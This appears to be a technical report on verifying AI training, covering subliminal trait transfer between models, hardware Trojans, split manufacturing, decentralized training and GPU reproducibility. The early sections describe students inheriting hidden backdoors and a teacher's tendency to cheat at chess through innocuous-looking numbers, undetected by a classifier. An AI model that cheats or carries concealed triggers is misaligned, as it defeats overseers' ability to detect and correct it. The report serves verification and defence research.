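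Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) replicated the effect in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, but found it uneven. They trained each student on 10,000 number sequences and compared it with a control student, whose sequences came from a teacher without the trait. One Qwen student named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 78% of answers, against 0.06% for the control. But preferences for some animals fell instead of rising, and Mistral's Ministral 8B showed almost no effect. The team also trained a simple classifier to tell one teacher's numbers from the control numbers. It scored 0.53 on a scale where guessing gives 0.50, so a verifier who inspected the numbers this way would not have noticed a problem.

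The effect extends beyond simple preferences. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher with a harmless backdoor, answering in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. They trained a student from the same base model on the teacher's number sequences, which contained neither names nor French. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. In another experiment, a student trained on numbers from a teacher that cheated at computer chess. The student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Some results depended on giving the student the teacher's probabilities for possible next tokens, instead of only its finished text. When the team tried to transfer the ability to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, a student trained only on finished text learned how to format its answers but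 not how to predict the outputs.

Researchers disagree about whether teacher and student must share a base model. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested whether three animal preferences would transfer in either direction between a Qwen model and OLMo, another open model. In four of the six cases, the student named the animal less often than before training. In the other two, the rate rose by 0.2 and 1.3 percentage points, and the team concluded that nothing had transferred.

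*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports thousands of tests on small models, which did find transfer between different models. The table below gives some of the results for students trained on number sequences. It counts a student as affected only if its preference was stronger than every control student's.

| Relation between teacher and student | Share of students affected | Median rise among those affected, in percentage points |
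|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared base model therefore makes transfer much stronger, but it isn't necessary. In one pair with different starting weights and data order, the student's preference rose by 61.1 points. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities, the preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, and sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage.

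Most of these results are for models with 160 million weights and for harmless preferences. With the Pythia models, the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights, but Tang and colleagues also observed it when they trained all of a model's weights.

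They also found a mistake in a public provenance record. They had planned to use published models that supposedly began from different random weights, but the starting weights were the same, so they had to retrain two models themselves.

### How close the likeness to Thompson's problem is

In both cases, a clean-looking input can produce a compromised result because of the tool's history. A provenance record that lists only "10,000 lists of numbers" omits which model wrote them. Testing the teacher does not fully make up for this omission. Tang and colleagues found that teachers with about equally strong preferences could transmit them to very different degrees, depending on how their training documents had expressed the preference. A verifier would therefore need records of the teacher's own training, and possibly of the models that produced the teacher's data. Wheeler similarly advises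 checking every compiler release before using it to build the next, because one unchecked version can corrupt later ones.

The main difference is that Thompson's source code is clean, so a different compiler will turn it into a clean program, whereas the numbers in Cloud's experiment carry the trait. If a second, honest trainer uses the same base model and the same numbers, the new student will probably acquire the trait too, and the two results will agree. For a verifier, this is closer to the xz backdoor, where rebuilding honestly from a bad input reproduced the malicious code.

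If the verifier replaced the teacher, as Wheeler replaces the compiler, and had an unrelated model write new number lists, there would be nothing to compare them with. No specification determines which random numbers a model should write, in the way that a language definition determines what a compiled program must do.

Checking the numbers for statistical traces may help in some cases. Tang and colleagues created artificial lists that kept only how often the teacher used each number. In the Pythia models, these lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer, so much of the signal was in simple frequencies that a verifier could measure. In the OLMo models, they produced only 5% to 36%, and the rest presumably depended on subtler patterns.

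Thompson's alteration was also deliberate and copied itself in full each time, whereas subliminal learning needs no attacker and students usually acquire a trait only in part. These experiments each followed a single step from teacher to student, so they do not show whether a trait would fade or build up over several generations of models. Training on data written by a model with a different base will usually weaken the transfer, but given Tang's evidence, a verifier cannot assume that it prevents the transfer.

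## Detecting hardware Trojans in finished chips

Even a verifier that checks the software thoroughly has to trust the processor that runs it. A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits made during design or manufacture. It could leak secrets, shut the chip down on command or corrupt its computations. No update can remove it, because it is part of the silicon.

### From design to package

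Engineers first use a specialised programming language to describe what a chip should do. Design software turns this description into a circuit of logic cells, small standard components that each perform a simple operation. It then produces a layout, a file with the position of every cell and wire. The design often includes ready-made blocks from other companies.

Most companies that design chips do not own an advanced factory. They send the layout to a contract manufacturer, called a foundry, which turns it into masks. The foundry uses the masks like stencils to print the circuit onto a silicon wafer layer by layer. The foundry or another company then tests the chips, cuts them from the wafer and seals the good ones in packages, and distributors ship them to customers.

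An attacker could intervene at almost any of these stages. The survey *Ten years of hardware Trojans* considers attacks by a member of the design team, a supplier of ready-made blocks and the maker of the design software, as well as attacks during fabrication, testing and distribution. One person may be enough. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that anyone with access to the layout files, at the foundry or on the way there, could swap one cell for another. Normal production would then copy the change onto the chips.

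### Functional tests, fingerprints and images

The cheapest check is to feed a chip test inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones. Factories already do this to find manufacturing faults. But those faults occur in random places, whereas an attacker chooses where to put a Trojan and can make it wait for a rare condition. Testers cannot try every input, because even a circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs (about 3 × 10^38). Dorschel and colleagues recommend functional and electrical tests as a routine measure, but warn that a Trojan with a rare enough trigger will pass them.

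Side-channel fingerprinting measures the physical by-products of computation, such as power use, timing, heat and electromagnetic radiation. Added circuits may change these slightly even if the outputs stay correct. Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues proposed a way to use such fingerprints in *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting* (2007). The verifier would take a few chips from a batch, record their fingerprints with a statistical model of the noise, and then examine those chips invasively to make sure they are genuine. The verifier could then test the rest of the batch against the fingerprints without damaging it.

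In power simulations, this method detected Trojans 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the main circuit. On a chip with 100 million transistors, a Trojan of that relative size would still have 10,000 to 100,000 transistors, while a single logic cell often has fewer than 20. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledged that finding smaller Trojans in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require companies to design chips differently. According to *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (2025), differences in manufacture, voltage and temperature still obscure the signal, and even a clear signal shows only roughly where on the chip the problem lies.

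Examiners can look for Trojans by imaging the circuit directly. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) describes how an examiner polishes or etches away the chip's layers one at a time, photographs each with an electron microscope and looks for differences from a sound chip. This works whether or not the Trojan is active, but it destroys the chip. X-rays can image a chip without destroying it, but high-resolution X-ray imaging has so far required a synchrotron, a kind of particle accelerator. Infrared imaging also leaves the chip intact but shows less detail.

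### The need for a trusted reference

Functional tests require a correct specification, fingerprints require chips known to be sound, and imaging requires either a sound chip or the design file. Chip researchers call a trusted reference of this kind "golden". A golden chip is hard to obtain because the surest way to check that a chip is sound is to take it apart, which destroys it. In Agrawal's method, the verifier measures a few chips and then takes them apart to check that they were sound.

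A design file is easier to use because it exists before the foundry receives anything. However, it also contains any Trojan inserted during design, so a chip that faithfully copies it will pass the comparison. The xz backdoor posed the same problem for reproducible builds. Design files are also trade secrets. An AI chip designer can use its own files to check its foundry, but a client or government normally can't, and would have to rely on the designer or on an inspector with access to the files.

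Building a Trojan detector into the chip does not solve the problem, because the factory that makes the chip could alter the detector too. Some researchers try to detect Trojans without a golden chip. *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026) proposes a way to do this with electromagnetic measurements, but notes that most other methods still need either reference data or labelled training examples. Another method, which Dorschel and colleagues attribute to Vashistha and colleagues, adds specially protected cells to the design so that an image-recognition program can learn from the chip under inspection what each cell should look like.

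Detectors that learn to recognise suspicious circuits often need no golden reference. But researchers usually develop them on small benchmark circuits, and *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* warns that full-sized chips differ from these. Full-sized circuits also need so much memory that a detector may have to sample them or divide them into pieces. This can cut the connection the detector needs between a Trojan's trigger and its effect.

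### Four chips under the microscope

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) is the most informative public test of imaging. The team examined four chips made with progressively newer manufacturing processes of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. The numbers are roughly the size of the smallest structure that each process can reliably produce. Moos had designed the chips during his doctoral research and had them manufactured, so the team had both the chips and their design files.

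The team could not add Trojans to finished chips, so it changed the four design files instead. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*, Moos altered the files after the chips were made, and his colleagues searched for differences between the files and the chips without knowing what or where they were. He made ten changes at random positions in each file. Four replaced a logic cell with a filler cell, which only occupies empty space, so that the chip seemed to contain logic an attacker had added. The other six substituted a different logic cell, to imitate an attacker who replaces logic. The 40 changes affected about 0.001% of the 3.4 million cells.

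The searchers worked in four steps:

1. They milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip until they reached the layer with the cells, and photographed it with a scanning electron microscope. The 65-nanometre chip alone required 4,225 images.
2. They joined the images and aligned them with the coordinates in the design file. This involved mirroring the picture, because they had photographed the chip from behind, and correcting small distortions from the joining.
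3. Wherever the file showed a filler cell, a program looked for vias, the vertical electrical connections that appear as bright dots in the images. Filler cells should have none.
4. For every logic cell, the program compared the image with that of another cell on the same chip that had the same label in the file. A poor match suggested a replacement.

The team therefore used the list of labels and positions in the design file as its reference. It did not need a golden chip or detailed drawings of the cells.

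| Process | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Time to take the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

In total, the team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms, about one for every 6,600 cells. A person could check that many by hand. Dust and debris affected 161 cells, and a single speck or hair could hide a whole row on the 28-nanometre chip. The computer analysis took two to five hours per chip.

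All three misses were replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip, which also had most of the false alarms. The team blamed image quality and expected a cleaner laboratory, a better microscope or better software to help. Co-author Steffen Becker told COMPAMED that a better microscope would cost millions of dollars. He also considered added cells the most likely form of attack, and the team found all of those.

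### Cells that look alike

The Bochum team published its images, and Dorschel and colleagues used them to test whether better images would be enough. Their program records only the positions of the vias. For each type of cell, it combines up to 50 examples into a standard pattern, which removes most of the dust and noise. It then checks whether each cell on the chip fits some other type better than the one in the design file.

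Using the original images, the new program found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the first study missed. False alarms for replacements fell from 343 to 91 on the 28-nanometre chip and from 136 to 30 on the 90-nanometre chip. They rose from 11 to 16 at 40 nanometres, and from 6 to more than 5,000 at 65 nanometres, where the program misclassified bright spots as vias.

Puschner's team placed its changes at random, but a real attacker could choose replacements that are hard to see. Dorschel and colleagues compared all pairs of cells that had the same width but different functions. Five pairs had identical via patterns at 28 nanometres, compared with one at 40, none at 65 and one at 90. A program that compares only vias cannot detect a swap between the cells in one of these pairs, however sharp the image. The original method, which compares the whole picture, also missed almost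 all such swaps.

The 28-nanometre cells were also more alike on average, and the researchers expect this trend to continue in newer processes. Their evidence is limited because they studied only one set of cells from each process.

Designers can avoid the problem by leaving out the nine cell types in the five identical pairs. When Dorschel and colleagues redesigned a small processor this way, its area grew by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still use the excluded cells, but they would no longer resemble anything in the design. A verifier who receives a finished chip can't use this method, or split production so that no single factory sees the whole design, because the designer must do both before manufacture.

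Some changes do not affect the shapes of the cells. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues concluded in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013) that certain alterations to the silicon itself do not show in ordinary imaging. Special microscope techniques can reveal some of them, but Dorschel and colleagues expect that applying the techniques to a whole chip would be costly and difficult.

*Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest using chip layouts for a newer, 7-nanometre process. Four teams with 23 designers in total tried to make the layouts resistant to Trojans, while three experts tried to insert Trojans into them. Even highly optimised layouts kept some exploitable weaknesses. The contest covered only the stage before manufacturing, so it shows that Trojans are difficult to prevent at 7 nanometres but not how well imaging would detect them in finished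 chips.

### From test chips to AI accelerators

AI accelerators, the GPUs and similar chips that train large models, are far bigger than these test chips. Nvidia's H100, announced in 2022, has about 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres of silicon, and TSMC manufactures it with a 4-nanometre-class process. Puschner's team took 36 hours to image slightly less than one square millimetre of its 28-nanometre chip. At that speed, one microscope would need about three and a half years to image an area the size of an H100.

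Several microscopes could share the work, and faster ones exist, but smaller features usually require finer images. The two older test chips took 12 to 16 hours per square millimetre to image, and the two newer ones took 37 to 50. An H100 would also produce too many false alarms for any team to review in the way Puschner's did. If Dorschel's program raised them at the same rate per square millimetre as it did on the 28-nanometre chip, there would be about 77,000 for replaced cells alone, and more if the H100's cells are packed more densely.

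An H100 package also contains high-bandwidth memory, which consists of several thin memory chips stacked on top of one another, and an examiner would have to separate and image each one. The programs that Puschner and Dorschel used compare logic cells, but most of a memory chip consists of storage cells, so we can infer little from their results about how well imaging would work on memory. Images of the circuits also cannot reveal altered firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware, so a verifier has to check the firmware separately through attestation.

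Because imaging destroys the chip, a verifier can inspect only a sample of a cluster's chips. If an attacker changed the masks, every chip made from them has the Trojan, and imaging one well-chosen chip could reveal it. If the attacker altered only some chips, or slipped altered ones into a shipment, the chance of finding one depends on how many chips the verifier samples. If 100 of the 16,000 GPUs in a cluster contain a Trojan and imaging never misses one, the verifier would have to destroy about 470 randomly chosen GPUs for a 95% chance of finding at least one. With ten altered GPUs, it would have to destroy more than a quarter of the cluster for the same chance.

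Imaging could plausibly detect Trojans in small security chips made with older processes, particularly if the designer cooperates and has avoided cells that look alike. It is not currently a practical way for an outside verifier to show that a training cluster contains no Trojans.

### Wrong results from honest chips

A verifier who cannot inspect the chips might look for wrong results instead, but chips that nobody has tampered with also make mistakes. In silent data corruption, a chip computes a wrong value without reporting an error. Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices, which would mean about 16 in a cluster of 16,000 GPUs. According to an article in Computer Architecture Today, "1 in 1000" counts chips with a defect that can cause such errors. How often these chips make them is unknown.

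Lockwood notes in *Silent data corruption* that Google reported silent data corruption every week or two in large training runs, and that Meta reported six cases in 54 days of training on about 16,000 H100s. The true totals are probably higher, because these errors are easy to miss.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Many of these honest defects behaved much as one would expect a Trojan to behave:

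- They depended on the data. Some GPUs made mistakes only in certain operations or with certain ranges of numbers. When the team repeated the computations that had raised an alarm, some GPUs gave a wrong result every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million attempts.
- They left no other trace. Temperatures, clock speeds and the hardware's own error counters looked the same as on healthy GPUs.
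- Standard tests usually missed them. Three testing methods that ran outside normal training found between 20% and 37.5% of the defective GPUs.
- They often appeared late. Only a quarter of the defects showed up in tests before the GPUs entered service, and 40% appeared after about a year. The GPU maker's analysis suggested that heavy use had gradually changed the electrical resistance of the circuits.

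These errors can affect the trained model. In one case, ByteDance's engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. The loss, a measure of the model's prediction error, suddenly jumped in at least six of them, at different steps in different runs. The engineers eventually traced the problem to a defective GPU.

Errors do not always show up so clearly in the loss. For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained models on faulty machines that a cloud operator had withdrawn from service. According to Zheng's summary, the weights can drift badly while the loss looks normal.

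When a replay fails to match the trainer's record, the cause may be a worn-out GPU, so the verifier should repeat the computation on other hardware before accusing anyone. ByteDance finds defective GPUs in a similar way, by running the same training steps on separate groups of machines and comparing the results. It had identified 40 this way by mid-2026.

Comparing the results of several chips running the same computation can show which chip is wrong, but not whether the cause is a defect or sabotage. This works only if the chips do not all make the same mistake. That is a reasonable assumption for random wear, but a Trojan in the shared masks could make every GPU produced from them give the same wrong answer.

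## Split manufacturing: dividing a chip between factories

In split manufacturing, the designer divides a chip's production between two factories so that the less trustworthy one never sees the complete circuit. The aim is to stop that factory from planning a Trojan, rather than to find one by inspection after it has made the chip.

### Transistors at one factory, wiring at another

A chip's transistors are at the bottom, and a stack of metal layers above connects them. Only a few factories in the world can make the smallest transistors, but older factories can add the upper wires, which are thicker. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, set up its Trusted Integrated Chips programme to exploit this difference. IARPA's *TIC Proposers Day* (2011) presented a plan in which a leading foundry abroad would make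 the transistor layers with 15 to 25 masks, and a secure American facility would then add wiring with one to eight more. According to the official notice, reproduced in SAM Daily (2011), the programme aimed to protect both the chip's security and the designer's intellectual property.

The first factory can still alter what it makes, but it does not know which logic cell feeds which. To sabotage a particular function, such as the handling of an encryption key, it would have to find the right cells among thousands that look alike. The protection therefore depends on the factory being unable to work out the missing connections.

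Designers have to choose how far up the stack of metal layers to split the chip. According to *A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* (2019), the first factory usually makes no more than three metal layers and the second makes the rest. A lower split hides more connections, but the lower wires are finer, so the trusted factory has to be more advanced. According to the abstract of a 2014 paper, reproduced by SemiWiki, researchers split 130-nanometre test chips after the first metal layer, judged this secure, and measured a negligible loss of speed and area. For a 4-nanometre chip like Nvidia's H100, a trusted factory taking over that early would need nearly the same technology as the untrusted one, which would defeat the purpose of using two factories.

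### What the transistor layers give away

Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri, in *Is Split Manufacturing Secure?* (2013), found in tests on benchmark circuits that the lower layers contain clues about the missing wires, contrary to the premise of split manufacturing. Ordinary design software places connected parts close together to keep wires short, and the parts' positions remain visible without the wires. The researchers correctly recovered 96% of the missing connections. The other 4% might still stop a thief who wanted a working copy, but a saboteur only has to locate one target.

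Rajendran and colleagues proposed changing the layout so that the obvious guesses would be wrong. Others then found weaknesses in defended layouts too. In *Rethinking Split Manufacturing* (2017), Sengupta, Patnaik and colleagues redesigned the defence in response to a stronger attack. *How Secure Is Split Manufacturing In Preventing Hardware Trojan?* (2017) also concluded that the method is "not inherently secure", and suggested moving vulnerable cells away from where an attacker would expect them.

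*Securing Computer Hardware Using 3D Integrated Circuit (IC) Technology and Split Manufacturing for Obfuscation* (Imeson, Emtenan and colleagues, 2013) replaces the assumption that guessing is hard with a numerical measure of security. It assumes a stronger attacker, who already has the complete circuit diagram and only needs to match the physical gates (simple logic cells) on the chip to the gates in the diagram. The designer moves selected wires to a separate layer that a trusted factory makes. A gate in the diagram is k-secure if, judging from the remaining wires, at least k physical gates could correspond to it. The circuit is k-secure if every gate in it is.

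If k is 1, the attacker may be able to identify the target with certainty. If k is 50 and there are no other clues, an attacker who alters one candidate has a 2% chance of choosing correctly. Raising k usually means rerouting more wires through the trusted layer, and these detours take up space and can slow the chip down. Garg and Rajendran describe a design procedure that seeks the highest k within a fixed limit on this overhead. A second step arranges the gates so their positions reveal as little as possible, because Rajendran's earlier result would otherwise apply here too.

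A high k is less reassuring if the look-alike gates all do similar work, because the attacker may not care which one it alters. *On the Limitations of Obfuscating Redundant Circuits in Frustrating Hardware Trojan Implantation* (Weidler, Gerdes and Chantem) examines this kind of limit in Imeson's approach. The limit could matter for AI accelerators, which contain thousands of copies of the same arithmetic units. A factory that only wants some results to be wrong doesn't need to understand the circuit. *Efficient and Secure Split Manufacturing via Obfuscated Built-In Self-Authentication* (Xiao, Forte and Tehranipoor, 2015) warns that the method "cannot fully prevent untargeted hardware Trojan insertions". It also says the method is expensive, slows chips down, or both.

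Split manufacturing is technically feasible, since several teams have made working split chips, including a reconfigurable chip (FPGA). But it did not replace the older practice of making the whole chip in a trusted factory, at least in its first years. Five years after IARPA's announcement, a speaker's abstract in the National Academies' *Optimizing the Air Force Acquisition Strategy of Secure and Reliable Electronic Components* (2016) said that the US Defense Department had "no current alternatives" to that practice. Research on better layouts continued, but nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated split manufacturing on a leading AI accelerator.

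### A slow trusted chip that checks a fast one

*Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby et al., 2016) divides the work differently. An advanced but untrusted factory makes a complete ASIC, a chip designed for one task, that performs a computation and produces a proof that the result is correct. A trusted factory with older technology makes a second chip that checks the proof. The security does not depend on secrecy, so the untrusted factory may know the entire design.

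The obvious alternative is to do the whole computation on the trusted chip, but this can require far more area and energy. A circuit's area grows roughly with the square of its transistors' size, and its energy use grows roughly with the cube. If the trusted factory's transistors are ten times larger, the same circuit takes up about 100 times the area and uses about 1,000 times the energy. Walfish, one of the inventors, estimated the penalty for relying on India's factories at about 10^8.

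Suppose the computation costs D on the trusted chip and the advanced chip can do it s times more cheaply. Producing a proof multiplies the advanced chip's work by h, and checking the proof costs C on the trusted chip. The two chips together are cheaper than the trusted chip alone if

C + hD/s < D, or equivalently h < s(1 − C/D).

If the advanced chip is 1,000 times cheaper to run and checking takes a tenth of the effort of computing, the proof can multiply the advanced chip's work by up to 900. If the advanced chip is only twice as cheap, the limit is 1.8, and it is normally better to let the trusted chip do everything. The arrangement therefore makes sense when the trusted factory is far behind and the computation is much easier to check than to perform.

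Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in training a neural network, is easy to check. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and columns in the standard way takes n³ multiplications. To check a claimed product M of matrices A and B, the verifier can use a method that the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s:

1. Wait until the other party has fixed M, then choose a random list r of n zeros and ones.
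2. Multiply B by r, and multiply the result by A.
3. Multiply M by r and compare the two answers.

If M is correct, the answers always match. If it is wrong, they differ at least half the time, so 20 rounds with fresh random lists cut the chance of missing an error to less than one in a million. Each round takes about 3n² multiplications. For n = 4,096, the full product takes about 69 billion multiplications and the 20 rounds take about one billion.

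Wahby's system, Zebra, uses more elaborate proofs that cover longer computations. The trusted chip again sends random questions that a chip returning false results is very unlikely to answer consistently. For a class of real computations, the two chips together matched or outperformed the trusted chip alone. Small computations may not benefit, because checking saves work only when the job is large enough.

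For a training run, this would give the verifier evidence that the numbers are right even if the factory was hostile, which split manufacturing cannot provide. It would not stop a Trojan from leaking data or shutting the chip down. Freivalds's test checks for exact equality, so GPU rounding would again force the verifier to accept a numerical tolerance. The trusted chip must also receive the matrices it checks, and an old chip might not be able to read them as fast as a modern cluster produces them. Cryptographic proofs of training apply the same idea without special chips.

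### Training a model in pieces

A training run can also be divided so that no computer holds the whole model. Alexander Long, the founder of Pluralis Research, told Fortune (2025) that in most projects that train models over the internet, every computer downloads the entire model. His company instead gives each computer only some of the layers.

Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agora* the company's largest run by number of tokens, which produced Pluralis-8B. They divided the model into seven stages of four to six layers each and copied each stage onto several machines. Coordinating programs pass each piece of text through one machine per stage, then send corrections back along the same route. Machines with the same stage regularly average part of their weights to keep the copies from drifting too far apart.

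The run lasted 40 days in May and June 2026 and used 330 machines from outside contributors, about 60 of them at a time. The model has 8.6 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens. The run processed 63% as many tokens per unit of available computing power as a conventional H100 cluster. This is substantial for machines with ordinary internet connections, though small by industry standards. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* notes that even the largest models trained this way have lagged far behind centralised training, with about 1,000 times less computing. Pluralis has since trained part of a 13-billion-weight model as a test of a newer version of the system, using 62.4 billion tokens, according to Pluralis Research's *What is Agora?*

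In the run that Avraham and colleagues describe, Pluralis's machines held copies of all seven stages and regularly saved checkpoints to cloud storage. This description does not support their claim that "no single party ever possesses the full weights" where Pluralis itself is concerned. They also acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized" and needed specific Pluralis machines. The claim is more plausible for outsiders, who could host only the five middle stages and so never got the first or the last through ordinary participation.

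Dividing the model by stage also assumes that nobody collects different stages over time. In the Pluralis run, 106 of the 208 internet addresses that gained admission did so more than once. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2025), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, offer a defence that makes parts from different times incompatible. Suppose one stage ends by multiplying its data by a matrix X, and the next begins by multiplying them by Y. The system picks a random invertible matrix T, replaces X with XT and Y with T⁻¹Y, and then discards T. Since

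(XT)(T⁻¹Y) = XY,

the model as a whole still computes the same function. But the new X no longer fits the old Y. The system repeats the change with a fresh T at regular intervals.

The team applied 10,000 such changes to two models with about 0.5 and 1 billion weights. With 32-bit arithmetic, the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, changed by less than 0.01. Making a change every 30 seconds while the models were in use increased response time by about 3%, and making one every 100 steps during training increased running time by 1.6%. The researchers then tried to repair a 1-billion-weight model assembled from mismatched parts by training it further, which took at least 60% of the computing needed to train a model of the same quality from scratch.

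So the defence makes theft resource-intensive, but the evidence comes from small models and simulations on a single machine. It also assumes that most participants are honest and that an attacker cannot observe the same input passing through the model at two different times. Avraham's report on Pluralis-8B presents the technique as an extension of Agora and does not mention using it in the run. The run also used AdamW, a common update rule, whereas Long's team chose Muon because it is compatible with the changing matrices.

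### Secrecy does not make the results correct

A contributor who sees only four of a model's 32 layers may find it harder to plant a specific behaviour in the finished model, just as a foundry that doesn't see the wiring may find it harder to aim a Trojan. Either can still produce wrong results. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), an early proposal for this kind of training, called for a separate way to verify participants' computations because the participants might be dishonest.

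Agora has only part of such a system. Before admitting a machine, it checks that the machine runs an unmodified copy of the software. Only Pluralis's own machines calculate the averages, and a contributor's software shuts itself down after repeated failures. These measures deal well with unreliable machines. But Avraham and colleagues write that once a contributor has joined, Pluralis has no privileged channel for confirming that the machine is doing its work. Pluralis Research's *Overview* of the system lists defences against participants who deliberately disrupt training as future work.

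The model's prediction error stayed close to that of a conventional training run over the first 27,000 of 60,000 steps, the only part compared. This is good evidence that dropouts and slow connections did not seriously harm training. It is weak evidence against targeted tampering, because the poisoned models of Hu and colleagues performed as well as clean ones on general benchmarks.

Having several contributors repeat the same work could expose wrong results, but Agora's design makes their results harder to compare. Machines that hold the same stage average only 5% of their weights every 20 steps, so it takes 400 steps to cover them all. Meanwhile, each machine trains a slightly different copy, so two honest machines will return different answers for the same text. To replay a section of the run, a verifier would need the weights of every copy involved, the route each piece of text took,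 and when the averages arrived.

Long's changing matrices would add to the difficulty, because an auditor who collected the stages one after another would, like a thief, end up with pieces that don't work together. Hashes would also be less useful, since each change of matrices alters them even if nobody has trained or tampered with the model. Long and colleagues acknowledge that their method prevents people from inspecting the weights and obstructs safety evaluations. They suggest that a diverse group of participants monitor the model's behaviour and publish the results, but behavioural tests are weak evidence against a backdoor with an unknown trigger. An auditor of Pluralis-8B could still ask the company for its checkpoints, but if a future run made the company's secrecy claim fully true, nobody would have a complete model to hand over.

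## Repeating GPU training bit for bit

A verifier with the complete model, data and code can replay a training step, but the result is clear-cut only if the same step always gives the same numbers. On GPUs, running the same computation twice or on different hardware often gives different results, which is called nondeterminism.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deterministic computation, which gives the same result every time on the same machine with the same software, from reproducible computation, which also gives the same bits on other hardware, such as a different model of GPU. Determinism is enough for a lab that wants to debug its own runs, but an outside verifier needs reproducibility unless it can get the same kind of chips as the trainer and arrange them in the same way.

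### Why the same step gives different numbers

Training programs mostly use floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. The computer rounds off whatever does not fit, so the order of additions can change the result. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in 16-bit arithmetic, where the largest possible number is 65,504. Let a = 65,504, b = −65,504 and c = 1. Then

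(a + b) + c = 0 + 1 = 1, but

a + (b + c) = 65,504 − 65,504 = 0.

In the second sum, b + c should be −65,503. But 16-bit numbers of this size are 32 apart, so the computer rounds to −65,504 and the 1 disappears.

The same additions in the same order give the same rounding error. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports tests in which trained language models ran on various NVIDIA GPUs without special settings. The results were identical as long as the GPU model, the software, the number format and the number of GPUs sharing each layer stayed the same. The only exceptions were some models compressed to whole numbers.

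The order of addition can change in more ways during training. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once. In the backward pass, the part of a step that calculates how to correct the weights, fast programs often let each thread add its share to a total as soon as it finishes. The order then depends on timing, so even one GPU can give two different answers. The order also depends on the kernel, a small program that performs one operation on the GPU. Training software may choose between several kernels based on the size of the matrices, the type of chip or a quick speed test, and different kernels add in different orders.

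Communication between GPUs can also change the result. In data parallelism, each GPU processes part of the batch and the GPUs then add up their corrections. In tensor parallelism, several GPUs share each matrix multiplication and often add up partial results. Using a different number of GPUs divides these sums in different places. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) moved a model with 8 billion weights from two GPUs to four and changed nothing else. Some of its predicted next tokens changed, 18 times as many in a 4-bit number format as in BF16, the usual 16-bit format.

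Finally, chips with different designs can give different results for the same calculation. When a chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third, it may round once or twice. Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. Most of the arithmetic in training happens in Tensor Cores, special circuits for matrix multiplication that NVIDIA has only partly documented. Badash and colleagues had two GPUs multiply the entries of (65504, 1, −65504, 1) by those of (1, 0.001, 1, 0.001) and add up the products. The exact answer is 0.002. An A100 gave 0.0020 and an L40S gave 0.

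Small differences can grow because each training step starts from the weights the previous one produced. Rhyner and colleagues trained the same model for 200 steps on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs with each manufacturer's own 4-bit software. The AMD and NVIDIA losses differed from the first step onward. The median difference was 0.75% on web text and 1.19% on program code, and the largest differences were 13% and 20%.

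### Fixing the order of operations

The most direct remedy is to write software that always adds numbers in the same order. PyTorch has a deterministic mode that does this and stops with an error if it has no deterministic version of an operation. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes that this mode guarantees identical results only within a single PyTorch release on a single platform.

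Some AI companies already make their training repeatable bit for bit for their own purposes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a Chinese company's report on its large language models, describes deterministic kernels for all of training and says they have "minimal performance overhead", but gives no overall figure. In one kernel, each part of the GPU keeps its own subtotal, and a later step adds the subtotals in a fixed order. The company wants determinism mainly for debugging, because engineers can then trace a sudden jump in the loss to its cause.

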